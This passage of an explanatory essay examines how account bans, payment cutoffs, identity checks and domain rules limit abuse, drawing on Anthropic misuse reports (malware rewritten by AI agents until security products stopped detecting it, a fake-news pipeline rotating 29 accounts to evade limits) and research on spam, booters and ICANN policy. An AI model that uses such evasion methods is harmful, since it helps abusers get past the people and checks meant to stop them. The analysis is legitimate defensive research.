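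A notice that lists particular copies of a file doesn't cover a new program written in another language, and a hash of the leaked file won't match it. Anthropic could send another notice, but would have to argue that the new version copies protected parts of the old one. Claw-Code's developers say it contains none of Anthropic's files. It may still infringe, because copyright can cover a close translation even when every line is different. But copyright doesn't protect the general methods a program uses.

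Anthropic might also have trouble showing that it owns all of the original code. Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and US courts don't grant copyright in work made entirely by AI. heise online therefore considers Anthropic's legal position weak. It may be stronger, because a court could still protect the parts that people wrote, selected or arranged. Either way, a host can check in seconds whether two files are identical, but it can't resolve these ownership questions for thousands of repositories.

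Jin had the original to work from and reproduced only the core of the program, so the rewrite doesn't show that AI can replace anything a company removes. The leak also didn't include the Claude models, so someone with a copy of the code still needs access to Claude, which Anthropic can refuse, or to another model. For competitors, though, the most valuable part of the leak may have been the design, which they could learn by reading the code once.

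AI can also rewrite malware to avoid detection. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and modified any that was detected until it no longer was. The group also used AI to register domains and set up the servers that sent its phishing emails, so much of its operation was automated. The human operators stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions. Anthropic warns that such a group could, "at least in theory", change its tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them, but doesn't say how long each rewrite took.

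### A fake-news pipeline in Bangladesh

One person in northern Bangladesh ran a largely automated operation that produced fake Bengali news supporting the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. A program named "fake_news_3.py" sent Claude requests for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, equivalent to 100 batches. The operator rotated through 29 accounts to avoid detection and usage limits, so each account produced three or four batches on average.

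Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator had already stored finished material on Google Drive, and a separate script scheduled videos for YouTube about a month ahead. Those videos could have kept appearing for weeks after Claude stopped writing new ones, unless YouTube or the operator removed them. Anthropic shared what it knew with the platforms but doesn't say whether they deleted anything.

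Anthropic expects the operator to try again with new accounts and has built detectors for the operation's typical behaviour. A script that always requests the same batch might be easy to recognise, though the operator could easily change the batch's numbers. Videos matching the material appeared on several channels, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. It does not report what the operator did after the bans.

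It is unclear how much harm a ban prevented in one larger operation. A French advertising company used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. About 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 fake commenters promoted them. Anthropic says it disrupted the network before it could build a real audience, but the articles had attracted little attention, so the network might never have found many readers even without a ban.

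### Operators who use several models

A political campaign in Kenya suggests how operators can keep working after one company bans them. The operator asked Claude for batches of 50 posts that would look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans. Anthropic found the operation after OpenAI told it about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. It isn't clear whether the operator turned to Claude because of a ban by OpenAI or had been using both companies' models all along. The posts apparently influenced nobody outside the network.

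OpenAI's tip let Anthropic ban an operator it might otherwise have missed. Moore and Clayton had recommended this kind of sharing to firms that remove phishing sites. Without it, an abuser who loses an account at one company can carry on at the next with the same instructions.

A Chinese app studio ran a dating scam using different companies' models for different jobs. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep talking. Another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired for video calls, and a third model made profile pictures.

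Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and shared information with the other AI companies and with Apple and Google, whose stores carried the apps. The studio could probably replace Claude with another conversational model quite easily. Losing all three models and its places in the app stores at once would be a bigger setback, because it would also have to find its customers again. The studio had prepared for removal from the stores by publishing more than 20 versions of the app, with differences meant to stop the stores from linking them. Anthropic doesn't report whether the apps stayed online.

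None of these scams or influence operations is known to have moved to a self-hosted open-weight model after a ban. This is weak evidence that such moves are rare, because the company's records would look the same whether an operator had moved or given up. The fake-news pipeline needed only short texts in Bengali, so an open-weight model might have been good enough. The operator would have needed suitable hardware or a rented server to run it, but would no longer have needed 29 accounts.

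A consultant used Claude to design surveillance software for Mali's state intelligence service. The software could monitor about 25 million SIM cards and write reports on the people using them. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped Claude from helping with further development. The ban had no effect on the system already in use, because it ran on the intelligence service's own computers with a local language model.

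## Cutting off payments, identities and domain registration

An abuser loses little when an account is banned if a new one costs a few cents. Takedowns may work better against things that AI can't generate, such as permission to accept card payments, a verified identity or a registered domain. Most of the evidence predates generative AI, but a language model still can't make a bank accept a fraudulent customer. The effect of a takedown depends largely on whether the abuser can find another supplier.

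### The banks behind spam

Around 2010, much of the world's spam advertised online shops selling medicines, replica watches and pirated software. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the supplier that these shops would find hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, traced the companies that supported each shop, and placed orders. For 76 purchases, they learned which bank had received the money.

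| What the shops needed | How concentrated the supply was | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | One registrar had almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web hosting | The largest host had just over 10% of the web servers | From $30 a month |
| Bank that accepts card payments | Three banks served more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods | At least five days, set-up fees and withheld takings |

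The purchases went through only 13 banks. Domain registration was fairly concentrated too, but a spammer who lost a domain could buy another from a different registrar within minutes. Concentration helps defenders only if switching is slow or expensive, so closing the few accounts that redistribute most uncensored models might not help for long.

The 95% is a share of spam, not of sales, and it is based on the assumption that every shop run by the same business used the same bank. Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for another four months and saw only one new bank. But hardly anyone was trying to close the accounts at the time, so this stability doesn't show how the sellers would respond to closures.

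### What happened when merchant accounts closed

Brand owners began to apply that pressure in 2011. An investigator would buy something from a shop, and the card network would use the payment to identify the shop's bank. The network could then fine the bank unless it closed the shop's merchant account, which receives card payments. To study the results, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, made 429 purchases over two years from 40 businesses that paid spammers a commission, and obtained records of about 170 complaints.

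A shop's account usually closed within 30 days of a complaint. Banks typically held back 10% of a risky shop's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds, and the shop could lose this money when its account closed. In many cases the loss could exceed $1 million.

The next table follows accounts that stopped being active, with and without a known complaint.

| Next purchases from the same business | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
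|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints mostly led pharmacies to switch banks. Pharmacy sales ended no more often after a complaint than without one. Sales of pirated software ended about twice as often after a complaint, but with only 16 accounts, this difference could be chance. Some purchases may also have failed because the shop recognised the researchers and refused their order.

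There is also stronger evidence that the software campaign worked. In November 2011 a large software company began to pursue every seller of pirated copies and each new account they opened. One business, OEMPay, told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member soon wrote that all such businesses had closed. The complaints may not be the only cause, because a Latvian bank that several of the sellers used was caught up in an unrelated banking crisis at about the same time.

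The surviving sellers adapted. The software shops, which had relied on four banks, spread to eleven new ones. In 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 about 70% carried a false one, such as the one for groceries. One software business took payments through a Spanish car-rental agency. Two others kept their accounts by dropping the complaining company's products, which left that company with no legal basis for a complaint.

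Investigations also became more expensive. Fourteen of the pharmacy businesses telephoned buyers to check that they were genuine, and McCoy (2016) later described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected investigators. McCoy and colleagues concluded that closing accounts "here and there" raises sellers' costs, but driving sellers out of business takes sustained effort against all of them.

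### PayPal's action against booters

Booters, the attack-for-hire sites whose domains police later seized, relied on PayPal. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) describes how researchers monitored the PayPal accounts of 23 booters for about six weeks from April 2014, then began reporting them to the company. PayPal froze the accounts and the money in them, and looked for other booter accounts itself.

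A booter's PayPal account lasted about eight days on average before the action and about three days afterwards. The share of booters able to take PayPal on a given day fell from 70–80% to about 10%, then varied between 10% and 30%. Seven of the 23 booters closed. One avoided long interruptions by using 22 accounts, each of which lasted less than two days on average. The researchers found and reported those accounts too, so the booter still risked losing its revenue.

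The researchers followed the booters for only a few weeks and had no comparison group. They also included only booters that had used PayPal at least once after the action began, which leaves out any that gave up immediately. Most of the survivors added Bitcoin, but many kept opening PayPal accounts and losing the money in them, which suggests that Bitcoin was a poor substitute.

Using a leaked database from vDOS, a large booter, Brunt, Pandey and McCoy report in *Booted* that the service earned more than $597,000 and launched 915,000 attacks over two years. PYMNTS quotes their finding that monthly revenue peaked at just over $42,000 before PayPal acted and had fallen by about half, to just over $20,000, by the last full month. Attacks fell by 40%, from a peak of just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000, according to Krebs on Security (2017).

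*Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) used the same database to show that customers who had paid through PayPal or similar services were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. The data can't show whether those customers went to another booter instead. PayPal was acting against many booters at once, so rivals would often have had the same problem. The effect could be smaller now because more people know how to use cryptocurrency.

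*Stress Testing the Booters* points out that payments between criminals are harder to disrupt than payments from the public. AI-enabled abuse involves both kinds. Nudify apps and dating scams need ordinary people to pay them, and payment companies have already pushed Civitai into banning models of real people. Suppliers of phishing kits sell to criminals, who can be expected to cope with unusual payment methods. The phishers themselves take money from stolen cards and don't need a merchant account.

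### The price of a fake account

Many platforms ask new users to enter a code sent to their phone. Specialist sellers rent out numbers that can receive these codes, often using SIM farms, which are racks of machines that hold many SIM cards. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a verification on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

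In December 2025, a verification cost an average of $1.02 for WhatsApp, 89 cents for Telegram, 10 cents for X or Instagram and 8 cents for Facebook, according to Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?*. A thousand for Facebook would cost about $80. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

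These prices cover only the code. A buyer still has to set up the account and may need to disguise where it connects from. The index also covers only some of the market. According to the method quoted in beSpacific's *The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index*, the researchers found 17 sellers and chose five, partly because their prices were freely available. Private dealers may charge more or less.

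Stricter rules might explain some of the price differences. Particle.news' *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts* reports prices of nearly $5 in Japan and about $3 in Australia, where SIM cards are more expensive and more tightly regulated. It also reports that a US number costs about $3 for WhatsApp but 8 cents for X, a gap the researchers attribute to stricter vetting by messaging apps. But Bluewin notes that WhatsApp and Telegram show a user's number to other people. A scammer posing as an American therefore has a reason to pay more for a US number, however strict the vetting is.

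These comparisons can't separate the effect of regulation from the price of a SIM card, and they don't show what happens when a country changes its rules. Strict rules in one country mainly raise costs for abusers who need a number from that country, since others can buy one elsewhere. Malaysiakini (2025) reported that sellers were offering more than 1.7 million verifications in Malaysia alone, and that those for X cost about 5 cents each.

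Trend Micro's *SMS PVA* says that platforms can't rely on blocking numbers previously linked to abuse, or those belonging to internet phone services, either, because the sellers have so many mobile numbers. Trend Micro sells security products, but the sellers' low prices support its argument.

Suspending fake accounts can raise their effective price for a while. Researchers bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts for roughly $5,000, or 4 cents each, and used them to help Twitter find and suspend millions more. Immediately after those suspensions, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought were already suspended when they arrived. Sellers didn't change their prices, so each working account cost about 42 cents. Two weeks later, only half arrived suspended, and a working account cost about 8 cents.

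### Identity checks by AI companies

Phone checks would hardly have affected the campaigns to copy Claude. At 10 cents each, checks for all 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February would have cost $2,400. Proof of a person's or organisation's identity, which Anthropic can require from suspicious users, should be harder to replace.

Fraudsters' heavy use of Anthropic's education, security-research and start-up accounts shows a problem with giving approved users access to sensitive capabilities. A security researcher may need a model for malware analysis that is blocked for the public. The more approved users can do, the more money or effort criminals will put into buying or faking approval.

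An identity check also establishes only who opened the account, so it misses a verified reseller who passes on other people's requests and a thief who uses a customer's stolen API key. A company therefore has to keep monitoring approved accounts. For instance, an account approved for one laboratory shouldn't be sending requests for hundreds of unrelated users. Outsiders would need to know how many banned operators these checks keep out, and for how long, to judge whether they work better than bans alone.

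### China's .cn rules

The clearest natural experiment with domain registration took place in China. For much of 2007 and 2008, .cn domains cost one yuan each (10 to 15 US cents), and spammers bought them in large numbers. On 14 December 2009, the body that runs .cn began requiring paper documents from buyers. The lowest reported price also rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) tracked the effect in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, using three collections of spam, a blacklist of spammers' domains and the registration dates of 1,000 sampled domains. New .cn registrations by spammers almost disappeared within days. Registrations of Russian .ru domains jumped, and from mid-January they matched the earlier .cn level.

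For about six weeks, spammers kept using .cn domains they had already bought. They then switched to .ru domains within a single week in late January. The total amount of spam didn't change.

In March, a 24-hour sample of spam contained 1,366 recently registered .ru domains for rogue pharmacies but only 18 from .cn, according to Krebs on Security's *Spam Site Registrations Flee China for Russia* (2010). Russia was about to introduce rules similar to China's on 1 April, but .ru still accounted for a third of all the domains that the security firm M86 saw in spam that August, as reported in eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*. The Chinese rules therefore kept spammers away from .cn for months without reducing spam elsewhere.

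The price and the paperwork changed together, so the data can't show which mattered more. Much of the fall in .cn registrations also came shortly before the announcement, and Liu and colleagues suggest that some spammers knew about it in advance.

They also studied a more targeted measure, in which the American registrar eNom agreed in September 2010 to act on reports of illegal pharmacies from LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies. By late January, eNom had suspended 825 (67%) of the 1,223 spam-advertised pharmacy domains registered with it, and another 57 (5%) had disappeared from the .com directory. Owners moved 151 (12%) to other registrars.

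The 67% overstates the effect of the suspensions, because 47% of the pharmacy domains at other registrars also disappeared early. At eNom, 72% did, so the agreement may have accounted for about 25 percentage points. Most of the suspensions came on 22 December, at least seven weeks after the spam in the study. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which spammers used a domain for less than six days on average. Spammers had probably got most of the use out of many of these domains before eNom suspended them.

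### What attracts abusers to a registrar

ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names, later paid for a broader study of phishers' preferences. *INFERMAL* (2025) examined 73 features of registrars and domain endings, including prices, identity checks and the speed of suspensions. The sample contained more than 29,000 domains, half used for phishing and half legitimate, according to CADE's *ICANN’s new study examines attacker preferences in domain registration*.

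The study estimated that each dollar off the price was associated with 49% more malicious domains, free extras such as web hosting with 88% more, and strict registration restrictions with 63% fewer. Registrars that let customers' software register domains or open accounts had 401% more. This automation especially matters for AI-run abuse, because it could let an AI pipeline buy a domain for each new page without human help.

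If the price effect compounded over a $10 increase, it would cut malicious registrations by about 98%, close to what happened to .cn. But the study compares registrars and domain endings with each other, so it shows where phishers prefer to buy, not how many would give up if every registrar raised its price.

The researchers used a second model to test whether a feature attracted only phishers or legitimate customers too, according to their slides for RIPE 90, a network operators' meeting. A registrar loses few honest customers by removing a feature that only phishers value, but honest customers like low prices too.

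### Checking a customer's other domains

A phisher often registers dozens of domains through one account. Under ICANN's current rules, a registrar that learns of one abusive domain does not have to check the customer's other domains, according to webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026). ICANN's *Preliminary Issue Report on a PDP on DNS Abuse* (2025) identified this and unrestricted automated registration for new customers as gaps. ICANN (2025) reported that public comments broadly supported work on both.

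ICANN's work on linked-domain checks has moved quickly by its own standards. Its policy body for endings such as .com, the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), approved the terms for a working group in January 2026. GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), published on 18 August, made eight preliminary recommendations. The proposals would require a registrar with usable evidence that one domain was abusive to investigate others linked to the same customer, according to CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals*.

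The proposal isn't yet in force. The public had 40 days to comment, and as of April, the group planned to submit its final report in September 2027 (ICANN, *At-Large Workspace on DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP 1*, 2026). Nobody has measured how much phishing such checks would prevent.

The potential gain from checking a whole account is large when it holds many domains. If a phisher has 50 domains in one account and victims report one, the registrar could remove all 50 before the phisher has used most of them to message anyone. The phisher could respond by opening a separate account for each domain, which would add little cost if each account required only a phone code. A registrar that only looked within accounts would then find no other domains. Comparing payment cards, contact details and registration patterns across accounts would be harder to evade but would also flag more innocent customers.

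Offenders are likely to move elsewhere in response to these measures too. ICANN's contracts with registrars don't set the rules for country-code domains, so phishers could switch to whichever was cheapest and least strict. They could also move their remaining domains before a registrar finished investigating. In October 2010, one pharmacy business apparently moved 100 domains away from eNom over three days to avoid further suspensions.

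### Costs to legitimate users

Measures against abuse can exclude honest people, as China's rules for .cn domains did. The rules barred individuals from registering and required a business licence as well as an identity card, according to Krebs on Security. Someone who wanted a .cn domain for a personal blog was shut out along with the spammers. Raising the price of domains everywhere would avoid such a ban, but Liu and colleagues note that every domain owner would have to pay the higher price.

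Unchecked abuse also harms honest users. Spamhaus (2009) reported that, before the rules changed, many networks outside China had begun to block emails that contained .cn links. Emails from a small business with a .cn address could therefore fail to reach its foreign customers.

Identity checks create privacy risks. A registrar or AI company that collects passports has to protect them, and a government may demand the records. Malaysiakini notes that people also use throwaway numbers to get around censorship and for research on public information. A dissident might reasonably prefer no account to one under a real name, and people without a suitable document can't open an account at all.

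An identity check can do harm without rejecting anyone, because even honest people who have the documents may refuse to share them and give up. When one of the pharmacy businesses in the study by McCoy and colleagues asked new customers for photo identification, a spammer who worked for it complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. A lawful service would probably lose far fewer customers, since people buying from an illegal pharmacy have unusual reasons to worry.

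Companies can limit checks to high-risk uses. A registrar could let anyone buy a single domain but allow only established customers to use automated bulk registration. An AI company could require identification for sensitive cybersecurity work but not for help with an essay. This approach affects fewer people but doesn't prevent abuse that needs only one account or domain.

Mistakes matter more when a private company controls something that has few substitutes. For example, a web designer might register 200 clients' domains through one account. If a criminal hacks one client's site and the registrar treats that as proof that the whole account is malicious, it could take 199 other lawful businesses offline. Some members of ICANN's working group warned that existing procedures may not give wrongly affected customers clear enough remedies, according to a meeting transcript from GNSO (2026).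 Others replied that suspensions fell outside the group's task and that contracts and laws already offer some protection.

The ICANN Business Constituency (2026), which represents business users, supports mandatory checks with deadlines, but also wants privacy safeguards and a way for customers to challenge mistakes. A duty to investigate is less dangerous than a duty to suspend, because it leaves time to tell a hacked customer from a criminal one. But investigating takes staff time, and a phisher can exploit the delay.

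Payment blocks raise a similar problem. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that US card issuers refuse certain kinds of online payment to banks known to serve spammers. Lawful shops at the same banks could also lose sales, and the goods spammers sell might be legal in the bank's own country. Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* mentions civil liberties as a concern. Levchenko and colleagues reply that US card issuers already block some online gambling payments this way. Complaining about individual merchant accounts is narrower, but it takes more work and lets sellers move to another bank.

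### Substitutes that make a scarce input cheap again

Abusers may find a substitute for anything these measures cut off, such as Bitcoin for PayPal, a .ru domain for a .cn one, a rented phone number for a real one, or a reseller's account for a banned one. AI might add more substitutes. If a company accepts a scanned document as proof of identity, an image generator may be able to produce a convincing fake. Someone who can't pass the check can use an open-weight model, which requires no account.

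A less convenient substitute doesn't completely undo a measure. vDOS could accept Bitcoin, but it lost about half of its revenue because most of its PayPal customers didn't switch. Spammers could move from .cn to .ru without their customers having to do anything differently, since people who click on a link rarely care how the address ends. Measures that affect the abuser's customers are therefore likely to last longer than those that affect only the abuser.

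Defenders can also pursue replacements as they appear. The campaign against pirated software did this with each new merchant account, so banks learned that taking on such a seller would quickly bring trouble. Domain rules would need the same coordination, but about 250 country-code domains have their own operators, and any operator that stays cheap and lenient can attract the abuse that the others turn away.
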